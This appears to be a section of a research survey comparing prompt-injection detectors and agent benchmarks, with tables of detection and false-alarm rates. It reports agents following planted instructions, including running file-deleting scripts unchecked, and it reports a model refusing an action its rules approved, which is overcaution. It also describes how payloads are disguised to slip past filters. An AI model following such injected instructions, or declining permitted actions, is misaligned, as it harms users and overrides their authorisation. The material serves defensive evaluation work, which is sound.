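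### Explicit instructions that read like business records

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, June 2026) tests guards against a different kind of subtle payload, one that fills a gap in the user's request. In its 215 scenarios, an agent works with services such as Gmail, Slack or Salesforce. A user might ask the agent to email a summary to "the account owner" without giving an address, and the planted text supplies one. An attacking model writes new payloads for each run and avoids the stock phrases of prompt injection.

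Five guards screened 133 tool responses with planted content and 110 clean ones. All the planted content came from four services excluded from the training data for AgentRedGuard, the researchers' own guard.

| Guard | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% (0 of 133) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% (0 of 133) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| WildGuard | 1.5% (2 of 133) | 0% (0 of 110) |
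| ProtectAI's detector | 9.8% (13 of 133) | 13.6% (15 of 110) |
| AgentRedGuard | 99.2% (132 of 133) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Llama Guard and WildGuard were poor candidates for detecting prompt injection because their developers built them to catch harmful content and jailbreaks in chats. The results for Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI's detector matter more because both tools target prompt injection. ProtectAI's detector flagged a larger share of the clean responses than of the attacked ones.

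The guards' failure on this benchmark is evidence that they miss inconspicuous instructions, whether explicit or implied. The benchmark does not label its payloads as one or the other, and some are explicit. In the worked example, a note in a customer record contains an explicit instruction about where to send account summaries, but it fits its surroundings because it is written like an audit-log entry.

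*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a separate study of fifteen detectors, supports this. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo's tasks to collect tool outputs with and without injections, then set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. The small version of Prompt Guard 2, which caught nothing in AgentRedBench, caught 60.9% of AgentDojo's injections. These injections use stock templates that address the model directly and tell it to drop its instructions. Some of the difference may come from the thresholds, because Dingeto and Leeney used the default.

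Liu also broke down the results on BIPIA, an older set of attacks planted in emails, tables and code answers. The hardest group consists of requests for unrelated, harmless work. The best detector not trained on BIPIA caught 39% of these, while PIGuard, which was trained on it, caught 93%. But PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the AgentDojo injections, all of which seek an explicit action.

The filters mostly recognise text that resembles their training data. They catch explicit instructions more often on average because public collections of attacks contain many of them. Even the surrounding format matters. PIGuard's training data included 53 of 62 attack texts from another benchmark as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 56% of the outputs containing the other nine.

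This explanation makes AgentRedGuard's 99.2% less surprising, because the small fine-tuned classifier trained on attacks from the same benchmark by the same two attacking models. Its detection rate was 85.5% and 90.0% against attacks by two other models, and between 82% and 89% when Dingeto and Leeney withheld a whole attack type from training. That is good generalisation for a small model. When it blocked tool responses, the attack success rate fell from 86–88% to 10–11% on scenarios where the attack had previously worked.

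However, both researchers work for StackOne, the company behind the guard, and they say it detects surface signs, such as audit-log markers and certain styles of domain name. They don't report testing it against an attacker who knowingly avoids those signs. The clean sample is also small, so finding no false alarms in 110 responses is compatible with an FPR of up to 2.7%.

### Emails that differ in one clause

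*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) makes a much tighter comparison. It uses 4,200 pairs of business emails generated by a language model. The two emails in each pair differ only in one clause. In one email, the clause claims that the reader's email assistant already has approval to reply, perhaps under a company policy or because a manager agreed. In the other, the clause is a neutral remark, for example that an automated reply would be fine.

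The generation rules removed easy ways to tell the two versions apart. Both had to mention the assistant, their lengths had to be within 15 words of each other, and neither could use stock injection phrases. The researchers then scored every email with Meta's two detectors, counting the claims of authority as attacks. The original Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43, and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59.

Guessing would score 0.5, and with this many emails, Prompt Guard 2's score of 0.59 is very unlikely to be luck. It does detect a faint signal, but one far too weak to use. The original detector ranked the pairs in the wrong order slightly more often than in the right one.

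Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that whether such a clause is an attack depends on what the user authorised. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. The judgment depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may flow. For an agent, those conditions include what the user has delegated. The planted clause falsely claims a delegation, and if the claim were true, the agent would be right to reply.

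The experiment paired each email with two user requests, one for only a summary and one for the agent to handle replies. Whichever clause the email contains, the agent should never send anything after the first request and should nearly always reply after the second.

### Should a filter flag these emails without seeing the request?

A filter that sees only an email's text can't be expected to tell whether an implied instruction is an attack, because that can depend on what the user asked for. For example, one user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a false claim of approval, while another asks for a reply to it. The right action differs, but the filter receives the same text both times and has to give it the same score.

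Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a general version of this for agents, and the same arithmetic applies to filters. If the filter flags this email with probability *q*, it has a 1 − *q* chance of missing the attack on the user who wanted a summary and a *q* chance of blocking the legitimate task of the user who wanted replies. The two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. A filter with a perfect AUROC on the 8,400 emails would catch every false claim and block every matching reply the second user asked for.

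The claim of authority also poorly predicts harm in this test. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as the agent, saw both the email and the user's request. When the user had asked only for a summary, it sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and to 49.8% of the neutral ones. A filter that blocked every email with the false claim and no neutral ones would therefore let through emails that led to unauthorised replies nearly as often.

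The best defense of filters is that they can act on how likely a message is to be an attack. It is unusual for an outsider to say that someone else's assistant has approval to act, whatever the user asked for. A sender can't create the user's permission by asserting it, and honest correspondents seldom have reason to mention it. If such claims are much more common in attacks than in normal mail, a filter could sensibly pause the agent and ask the user, who would need only a moment to confirm a true claim. The claim is in the text, where a filter could find it, and AgentRedGuard shows that a small classifier can learn similar cues without seeing the user's request.

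This is a good reply, but it changes the filter's job from recognising attacks to picking out claims that someone should check. Whether that works depends on how often genuine business email contains such claims, which these synthetic pairs can't show. It also doesn't help with the third invoice email, where an ordinary sentence implies that the supplier has new bank details. Honest suppliers also change banks and say so. Even knowing what the user requested wouldn't help the filter, because the user did ask the agent to pay the invoice, so someone has to check the new details with the supplier.

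Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks can remove the ambiguity. Their proof applies only when a legitimate case and an attack look identical to the agent, and they don't claim that every deployment contains such a pair. Confirmation from the user or proof of the sender's identity would let the agent tell many such cases apart. They also argue informally for the broader claim that attackers can always find a context that no available check covers, but whether this holds depends on what a particular agent can verify.

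Results so far are mixed on whether giving a detector the user's request improves detection. Liu gave two general-purpose models the request along with each tool output and asked whether the output contained an attempt to get the assistant to do something the user hadn't requested. At a 1% FPR, they caught 55% to 57% of the AgentDojo injections, compared with 82% for the best dedicated detector. Passing the request to a small detector called Sheltron cut its detection rate from 20% to 9% and raised its FPR on clean AgentDojo outputs from 11% to 26%. However, its developers don't document this use, and it may not have been trained on such inputs.

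Dingeto and Leeney's initial results looked better, but their guard had learned which requests came from the attack set. This version took the request and the tool response together as input, and it caught every held-out attack with no false alarms. When they paired clean responses with requests from attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of the clean responses. After they corrected the training data, its output did not depend on the request.

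Neither study used payloads like the one-clause emails, for which the user's request matters most. AgentDojo's templates are recognisable without it. A more direct test would give a capable model all four combinations of email and request and ask whether the user had authorised a reply. The Llama agent's 54% suggests that seeing the request isn't enough, but that agent was choosing an action. A model asked only to judge permission might do better.

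### False alarms from attack words

A filter that reacts to typical attack wording can also flag harmless text that contains it. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls this over-defence and introduces a test set, NotInject, to measure it.

To find trigger words, the researchers ranked every word by frequency in a collection of attacks and again in a collection of normal requests. Words that ranked much higher among the attacks became candidates, and a language model and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and the researchers reviewed them. The final set has 339 sentences, with 113 each containing one, two or three trigger words. For example, a programmer might use a trigger word harmlessly when asking whether she can ignore a warning in her code.

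Everything in NotInject is harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. The table compares the guards' results on NotInject with their results on ordinary clean text and on attacks.

| Guard | FPR on NotInject | FPR on ordinary text | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (original) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
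| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The difference between the first two columns is the best sign of a trigger-word problem. ProtectAI's detector flags harmless text about three times as often when it contains attack words. The original Prompt Guard flags most ordinary text even without them, so its high detection rate means very little.

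InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector, shows no such increase. They trained a first version and then tested it on each token in its vocabulary. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless examples from those tokens and retrained the model from scratch. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and its detection rate rose from 76% to 77%. So a detector can become less sensitive to the words without missing more attacks.

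Newer guards do much better on NotInject, with rates far below 99%, though the number of trigger words still matters for some of them. *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) reports that Granite, the most affected of the guards it compares, flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and the study's own LLaDA-Guard flagged nothing.

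However, these newer guards are general safety filters, and a filter can pass NotInject without detecting injections at all. In each study, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only one of 339 sentences, but it caught just 28% of Li and Liu's attacks and none of Dingeto and Leeney's. A low FPR on this test shows that a guard works well only if it also catches attacks at the same threshold.

A detector can also pass NotInject and still raise many false alarms inside an agent. Liu found that InjecGuard gave the same scores as PIGuard on every input in the study, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean tool outputs. Those flags would have stopped 60% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged one short confirmation of a password update with near-certainty, though the message contained no instruction. Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of the clean outputs.

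Many of PIGuard's false positives come from formatting. Tool outputs are full of field names and punctuation that ordinary prose lacks. When Liu removed the field names from one set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false positive rate dropped from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate barely changed.

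## How well does detection work on pages taken from the live web?

The best general-purpose models catch nearly all the injections that researchers have collected from live web pages, but they also flag many clean pages. In one large test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged about 97% of the attacked pages and 14% of the clean ones. A much smaller detector trained for this task caught slightly more, with about a tenth as many false alarms. These figures mostly describe payloads that give explicit commands in visible text, because the test included few others.

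*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair consists of a page with an injection and a copy without it. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a live website. The other 6,488 reuse synthetic injections from the earlier benchmark in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025).

Most of the researchers on both projects are affiliated with Perplexity, which makes Comet, the browser agent examined in Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Perplexity has an interest in showing that its detector beats larger firms' models, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the comparison.

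### From captured pages to matched pairs

Chen and colleagues drew their candidates from pages that a working browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. They took about 603,000 pages that the agent's own injection classifier had flagged, and added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 text patterns. They removed duplicates and masked personal details.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then each voted twice on whether a page contained an instruction that tries to redirect an agent from its task. A page needed four of the six votes to count as containing one, so at least two models had to agree.

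| Stage | Production pages left | BrowseSafe entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,152,315 | 7,297 |
| After removing duplicates | 1,092,957 | 7,297 |
| After the vote | 58,036 | 7,297 |
| After rewriting | 48,092 | 6,854 |
| After checking all page views | 33,561 | 6,503 |
| After final review | 32,187 | 6,488 |

Only 5.3% of the production pages passed the vote. Even if the classifier had flagged every page that passed, roughly nine in ten of its flags would have failed the vote.

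This selection favours payloads that automated filters recognise. An injection that both the classifier and the text patterns missed never became a candidate, and one that most of the voting models missed was discarded. GPT-5.5 was later tested on pages that its own votes had helped to choose, so its high score can't show how many injections it would miss on the open web.

Next, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the pages to protect privacy. It replaced names, brands, addresses and prose with invented equivalents but kept the layout and the facts the user's task required. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the results, and people inspected about 10% of them. The researchers inserted the original injection verbatim into each rewritten page to make the attacked version, and kept a version without it as the paired control.

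The researchers then produced four views of both versions: the HTML source code, Markdown (simplified text with light formatting), the accessibility tree (a structured outline that browsers build for screen readers and similar software), and a full-page screenshot. The injection had to appear in all four views of the attacked page, and the control had to look benign in all four. If a pair failed, they moved the injection elsewhere on the page and tried again, dropping the pair after three failures.

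### Why every attacked page has a clean copy

If a benchmark takes its attacked pages mostly from forums and its clean pages mostly from news sites, a detector could score well by flagging every forum, without learning anything about injections. Liu and colleagues' WAInjectBench has no matched controls, so a detector might exploit differences of this kind.

In BrowseSafe++, every attacked forum page has a clean copy on the same topic, in the same style and with the same legitimate buttons and instructions. A detector that used only these shared features would give both pages the same verdict and be wrong about one of them, so its accuracy would be exactly 50% and its detection rate would equal its false positive rate (FPR).

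The rewriting may have left a different shortcut, though. Haiku rewrote most of the prose on each page but not the injection, so the injection could stand out by its style. A detector trained on thousands of these pages might learn to find text that Haiku didn't write. This would mainly help the researchers' own detector, because the general-purpose models had no such training. Running that detector on the original pages would show whether it relies on this shortcut.

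### Similar F1 scores, different detectors

Chen and colleagues tested sixteen existing models on 9,175 pairs that they had kept out of training. Each model received one view of a page and a detection prompt, but not the user's task. The researchers report F1, accuracy and FPR. Because half the pages are attacked, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean pages that the model leaves alone. Rearranging gives:

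detection rate = 2 × accuracy − 100% + FPR

For GPT-6 Astra on HTML, this is 2 × 91.10 − 100 + 14.32, or 96.5%. The same calculation gives the last column of the table.

| Detector, on HTML | F1 | Accuracy | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained on the pairs) | 98.29% | 98.30% | 1.35% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55% | 91.10% | 14.32% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32% | 88.32% | 20.99% | 98% |
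| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22% | 86.80% | 25.32% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (refusals count as flags) | 86.56% | 85.36% | 23.57% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50% | 88.03% | 4.03% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90% | 65.45% | 66.92% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76% | 54.75% | 1.41% | 11% |

(Opus 5.5 gave no valid answer for about 4% to 5% of pages, so its answered pages are not split exactly in half. Correcting for this changes its detection rate by less than one percentage point.)

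Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same F1 but would make very different errors when screening pages. Out of 1,000 attacked pages and 1,000 clean ones, Fable would miss about 57 attacks and wrongly flag 236 clean pages, while Opus would miss about 200 attacks and wrongly flag 40 clean pages. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a task interrupted by a false alarm, which F1 doesn't measure.

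Fable's result also depends on how the researchers count refusals. The model refused to judge 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. Counting a refusal as a flag makes sense if the screen blocks any page without a verdict. Among the pages it did judge, Fable caught about 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.5% of clean pages.

Haiku's F1 of 73.90% looks respectable until one compares it with flagging every page, which would score 66.7% on this test.

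Some of the false alarms may come from the test. While building it, the researchers rejected any control that didn't look benign in all four views, apparently with Sonnet 5 as the judge. Sonnet 5 still flagged a quarter of the remaining controls when given the detection prompt. The prompt includes warnings about imitation domains and fake services, and the rewritten pages are full of invented companies and addresses. The models might raise fewer false alarms on pages with real names, or with a different prompt.

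### How BrowseSafe-Guard learns from the pairs

BrowseSafe-Guard has two detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, both based on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The text detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run on a rented GPU, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

The detector gives a page a raw score *f*, which can be any number, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion. For each pair, training tries to minimise this loss:

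½ [BCE(*f*(attacked), 1) + BCE(*f*(clean), 0)] + λ × softplus(*m* − *f*(attacked) + *f*(clean))

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong classification. It grows when the attacked page scores too low or the clean page scores too high. These terms train the detector to classify a page without a clean copy to compare it with, since none is available in real use.

The part after the plus sign is the paired ranking term, which depends only on the gap between the two scores and pushes the attacked page to score at least *m* points higher than its control. The softplus function, ln(1 + exp *z*), turns the shortfall *z* into a smooth penalty. Chen and colleagues set *m* to 0.5 for text. The penalty is then 0.08 if the attacked page scores three points higher than its control, 0.97 if the scores are equal, and 1.70 if the control scores one point higher. The constant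 λ, which is 0.75 for text, weights this penalty.

Now suppose the detector starts scoring all forum pages as more suspicious, which adds two points to the scores of both the attacked page and its copy. The gap between the scores doesn't change, so the ranking term doesn't fall. To reduce it, the detector has to pick up on something that is on the attacked page and missing from its copy.

The researchers report no version trained without the ranking term, so its contribution is unclear. The classification terms alone would discourage the forum shortcut, because the shortcut would misclassify one page of every pair.

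The text detector is trained only on the area around the injection and the matching area of the control. In use, it scores overlapping 512-token windows and gives the page the highest score. It can therefore still flag a long page that contains a short injection.

### The same page in different views

An agent may read a page in any of the four views, so a screen has to work in the view its agent uses. The table below gives derived detection rates followed by FPRs.

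| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 22.7% | 98% / 19.2% | 98% / 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% / 25.3% | 98% / 21.0% | 99% / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |
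| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77% / 17.3% | 60% / 11.4% | 69% / 12.2% |

Chen and colleagues stress that the view changes how models rank by F1. For instance, GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 5 on HTML but loses to both on Markdown. In the table, these three models catch 97% to 99% of the attacks in every view, so false alarms seem to cause most of the changes in rank. The view also has a large effect on how many attacks DeepSeek catches.

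BrowseSafe-Guard does best by far on HTML. The researchers also tested it with a stricter threshold that kept its false positive rate near 1% in every view. Its F1 scores at that threshold imply that it caught about 97% of attacks in HTML but only 83% or 84% in the other two text views. HTML may retain clues to how a passage got onto the page, possibly including traces left when the researchers inserted the attacks.

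The same model also catches different attacks depending on which view of the page it reads. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view, and 87.7% in at least one of the three text views. However, blocking a page when any view is flagged would also combine the false alarms, giving GPT-OSS a false positive rate of at least 35%, its rate on the accessibility tree alone.

On screenshots, the image version of BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 93% of attacks with a false positive rate (FPR) of 6.1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the four general-purpose models, caught 83% with an FPR of 28.1%. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 95% of attacks in HTML but only 25% in screenshots. The screenshot tests didn't include any of the strongest models, so these results may not apply to them.

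### Hidden and visible placements

BrowseSafe++ records where each injection sits, but Chen and colleagues don't report detection rates by placement. Only about 8% of the injections are labelled as being in places that browsers normally don't display, such as HTML comments, hidden form fields and structured data. The equivalent figure in Khodayari and colleagues' survey of the web was 70%, although half of their prompts were in HTTP headers, which BrowseSafe++ doesn't include as a placement.

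Every injection had to appear in a screenshot, which probably removed many hidden ones. Text that a browser doesn't display can't pass this check unless someone moves it into view, which the researchers tried when a pair failed. The checks at this stage eliminated 30% of the remaining production entries. The final set still includes 246 injections labelled as HTML comments, even though a screenshot can't show them. The labels may record where an injection was originally placed, or the check may have let some through.

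The earlier BrowseSafe test compares hidden and visible placements of injections. Zhang and colleagues built its pages from real web content and synthetic attacks, then tested more than 20 models and model settings on the HTML. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean pages that a model correctly does not flag.

| Placement | Visible to people? | Attacked pages | Mean balanced accuracy |
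|---|---|---|---|
| Data attribute | No | 276 | 91.6% |
| Hidden form field | No | 104 | 91.6% |
| HTML comment | No | 127 | 90.9% |
| Text hidden by styling | No | 169 | 87.4% |
| Descriptive attribute, such as an image's alternative text | No | 105 | 86.8% |
| List item | Yes | 9 | 81.3% |
| Paragraph | Yes | 1,028 | 75.2% |
| Table cell | Yes | 2 | 71.1% |
| Footer | Yes | 15 | 69.1% |

Weighted by number of pages, balanced accuracy averages about 90% for hidden placements and 75% for visible ones. Half of each score comes from accuracy on the same clean pages, so the 15-point gap implies a gap of about 30 points in the detection rate. The detector that Zhang and colleagues trained caught nearly every attack in an HTML comment but only about 74% of those in paragraphs. Prompt Guard 2 caught roughly half of the attacks in comments and attributes and almost none in paragraphs.

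But the hidden attacks also had different wording. The researchers inserted fixed, undisguised commands into the page's source code, whereas for most visible placements, a language model rewrote part of the page to blend the attack into the surrounding text. Either the position or the wording could therefore explain the gap. A cleaner test would put identical sentences in both places.

Some evidence suggests that an attack's position on the page affects detection in its own right, at least for a trained detector. When Zhang and colleagues withheld some placements from training and tested on those, F1 fell from 90.5% to 78.8%. Withholding some attack types reduced it only to 86.3%, and F1 was slightly higher on websites the detector had never seen. The detector had evidently learned something about where attacks usually appear.

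A filter that reads only extracted text, like those in the résumé study, can't use a payload's hiding place as a clue.

### Wording, attack type and language

BrowseSafe++ labels the wording of 96% of its live injections as explicit, 3% as indirect and 1% as stealthy, although some of these counts include injections with no specified style. Chen and colleagues don't give separate detection rates for the three groups.

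In the earlier test, mean balanced accuracy was 84.6% for explicit commands, 78.1% for requests phrased as routine procedure and 75.3% for wording designed to pass as ordinary content. The detection rate differs by about 19 points between the most and least explicit groups. Zhang and colleagues don't report styles separately for hidden and visible placements, so the effects of style and placement may overlap.

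The only live-web results broken down by attack type are for Markdown pages. Detection on these pages was 14 to 16 percentage points lower for payloads that try to change the agent's role, override its preferences or tempt it with available tools, but only about 4 points lower for payloads that openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions. The researchers capped Markdown pages at 40,000 characters, which may have cut off some injections, but this can't explain much of the drop, since Sonnet 5 still flagged 98% of the attacked Markdown pages. More likely, stock phrases remain recognisable without the markup, while subtler payloads lose some of the context that made them detectable.

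In 24.4% of the BrowseSafe++ pairs, the injection and its page have no language in common, most often because an English injection sits on a page in another language. That mismatch could help a detector, but no detection rates by language are available to check this. In the earlier benchmark, non-English attacks were the hardest of eleven types to detect, with a mean balanced accuracy of 76.0%. The other types ranged from 80.2% to 85.0%, which corresponds to a detection rate about 8 to 18 points lower for the non-English attacks. There were only 184 such attacks, all synthetic, so the result is a reason to test languages separately but not a reliable estimate for the live web.

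### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

A model that detects an injection when asked to look for one may still follow it during a task. Chen and colleagues also ran fifteen of the models as agents on the same attacked Markdown pages, giving each a user's request to complete and simulated tools for actions such as sending email. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each agent had followed the injection in its answer or attempted tool calls.

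The agents followed 11,035 injections, and in 8,182 of these cases (74%) the same model had flagged the page in the detection test. The percentage is high partly because most of the stronger models flag nearly every attacked page, including those whose injections they later follow. Comparing individual models is therefore more informative.

| Model | Pages where it flagged the injection but also followed it |
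|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra both flagged at least 97% of the attacked Markdown pages, but Sonnet 5 followed the injection after flagging it on about twelve times as many pages as GPT-6 Astra did. Llama 3.1 8B followed the injection without flagging it on 19% of pages.

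The set-up made the agent more likely to follow injected instructions, because it gave the agent little encouragement to stop and question the page. The agent had instructions to work out every step, carry it out with the tools and never pause for confirmation. It also received a further message with orders to go ahead with everything that needed doing.

The judging rule was also lenient. It counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including an attempted tool call that never ran or a change of tone that only the injection had requested. In a separate test on 1,024 tasks that required the attacker's whole goal to be achieved, the original injections worked against Sonnet 5 in 2.1% of cases and against GPT-5.5 in 0.5%. Success rates rose sharply once an attacker could revise the payloads. The two tests used different tasks and prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable,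 but many of the cases in the table were probably partial or harmless compliance.

A model can easily detect a payload when screening input and still be redirected by it when acting as an agent, so good detection scores are a reason for developers to run a separate screen. The researchers ran detection and the task in separate sessions, so their results don't show whether Sonnet would have resisted more often if prompted to check the page before starting work.

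## Do agents obey obvious payloads less often than stealthy ones?

Agents do not consistently obey obvious payloads less often than stealthy ones. In the largest comparison, eight coding agents carried out planted instructions that no user would ever want about 38% of the time, and instructions that could be legitimate in some settings about 41% of the time. The choice of model mattered far more than the kind of payload. In a smaller study, the most conspicuous wording had the highest success rate. It is still unknown whether hiding a payload from people makes an agent more likely to obey it, because none of these studies tested the same instruction both visible to people and hidden from them.

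Here the payload has already reached the agent, so filtering doesn't affect the result. Agents may still obey payloads that are easy to detect, as with the models that flagged injections and followed them anyway.

### Obvious and contextual instructions in skill files

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on poisoned skill files. A skill is a folder containing a main file of instructions for a certain kind of work, such as editing presentations, and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. At first the agent sees only the skill's name and a short description, which its software adds to the system prompt. It opens the main file when a task seems to call for the skill.

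Most users get skills from third-party developers through public collections, and few read them closely. The presentation skill in this test is about 253,000 characters long, so hardly anyone would notice a payload planted there, even though anyone who opened the file could read it.

Skill files also lack a clue that agents can use elsewhere. A command addressed to an AI system looks out of place in an invoice, and developers can train a model to ignore it. A skill file consists entirely of instructions, so an agent can't ignore them all and still use the skill. It has to work out which instructions are malicious.

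The benchmark has 30 obvious payloads and 41 contextual ones across 23 skills. An obvious payload is an instruction to do something harmful in any circumstances, such as deleting all the user's files or sending phishing emails to every contact. A contextual payload is an instruction to do something that may be fine or harmful depending on the organisation's rules, such as backing up every edited document to a particular server.

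"Obvious" therefore describes the harm, not how easy the payload is to notice. One obvious payload amounts to a ransomware attack, but it appears in the file as a data-security procedure at the end of a list of sensible coding principles. In another, the skill file only instructs the agent to run a file-checking script, but the script deletes the user's files. The agent can't recognise the attack unless it opens the script first.

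Each model ran in its own company's coding tool (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI), inside an isolated container. A separate language model judged from the output, files and command log whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the attack.

The researchers ran each contextual payload under three conditions: the agent's instructions had no rule about the action, forbade it, or approved it. Carrying out an approved action is correct behaviour, so the last column of the table isn't an attack success rate.

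| Model | Obvious | Contextual, no rule | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
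| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Unweighted average | 38.1% | 41.1% | 26.4% | 43.5% |

(Three other models have results for contextual payloads only. The paper's prose gives a range of 41% to 79% for contextual payloads with no rule, but its full table gives 8.6% to 67.6%. The table's figures all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 139, so it is the safer source.)

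With no rule, five of the eight models carried out contextual payloads more often than obvious ones, by 3 to 17 percentage points. Codex-Mini and Sonnet carried out obvious payloads more often, by 11 and 14 points, and Haiku showed no difference. There were 82 attempts with obvious payloads and 139 with contextual ones, so for a model that carried out about half of them, a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be chance. The differences between models are much larger than that. Haiku's low rates may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 65% of the users' own tasks in this condition, compared with 96% for Opus.

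Even a clear gap between the two sets would be hard to interpret, because they differ in what the attacker wants, in wording and in the skills that carry the payloads. Schmotz and colleagues list success rates for ten of the skills. Five are at 0%, while the Word and presentation skills reach about 45%. A set with more payloads in those two skills could look more dangerous whether its payloads were obvious or stealthy.

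Success also seems to depend on the individual payload, with some rarely working wherever they were placed and others working often. The researchers placed each of 36 obvious payloads at five different points in its skill file, and Sonnet carried out 66.7% of them at least once. If each attempt had had an independent 46.3% chance of success, Sonnet would have carried out about 96% of them at least once. This is only a rough check, because the 36 payloads are a different selection from the 82 in the table.

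Concealing the payload from the agent did raise the success rate. When the skill file contained the harmful instruction itself, agents carried out 53.7% of obvious payloads and 53.8% of contextual ones. When the file pointed to a script containing the instruction, the rates were 62.8% and 71.8%. Schmotz and colleagues found that in many cases the model ran the script without checking it. These averages are higher than those in the table above, so they must cover a different mix of models or payloads. They again show almost no difference between obvious and contextual instructions when both are in plain text.

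### A contextual instruction in full view

Suppose a skill contains an instruction to share a summary with the team through a collaboration service. Sharing it is normal if the agent has been editing internal documentation, but is a data leak if the agent has been working with passwords. The agent may not be able to tell from the wording alone whether to follow the instruction, because that depends on what the data is, who runs the service and what the organisation allows. A filter has the same problem with an email claiming that the assistant already has approval to reply.

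Without a rule, there may be no right answer to whether an agent should obey a contextual payload. Schmotz and colleagues say that the agent should arguably be cautious, but that penalising it heavily for obeying would reward models for refusing legitimate work. So only the 38% average for obvious payloads is strictly a failure rate, not the 41% for contextual ones.

A rule forbidding the action cut the average rate at which the eleven models carried it out from 42.5% to 30.3%, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash carried it out slightly more often. A rule approving the action raised the rate for seven models and lowered it for four. An agent that applied the rules perfectly would carry out the action 0% of the time when it was forbidden and 100% of the time when it was approved, but no model's two rates differed by more than 30 points. Opus carried out the action more often when a rule forbade it (7.2%)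 than when a rule approved it (1.4%).

Opus seems to have treated the approval as part of the attack. In one printed example, it labelled a rule authorising uploads to a named server as an attempted injection. This response is understandable, because text that orders the agent to comply and approves sending files to an unfamiliar address looks like something an attacker would write. Schmotz and colleagues tried a few other framings, but none reliably improved the results.

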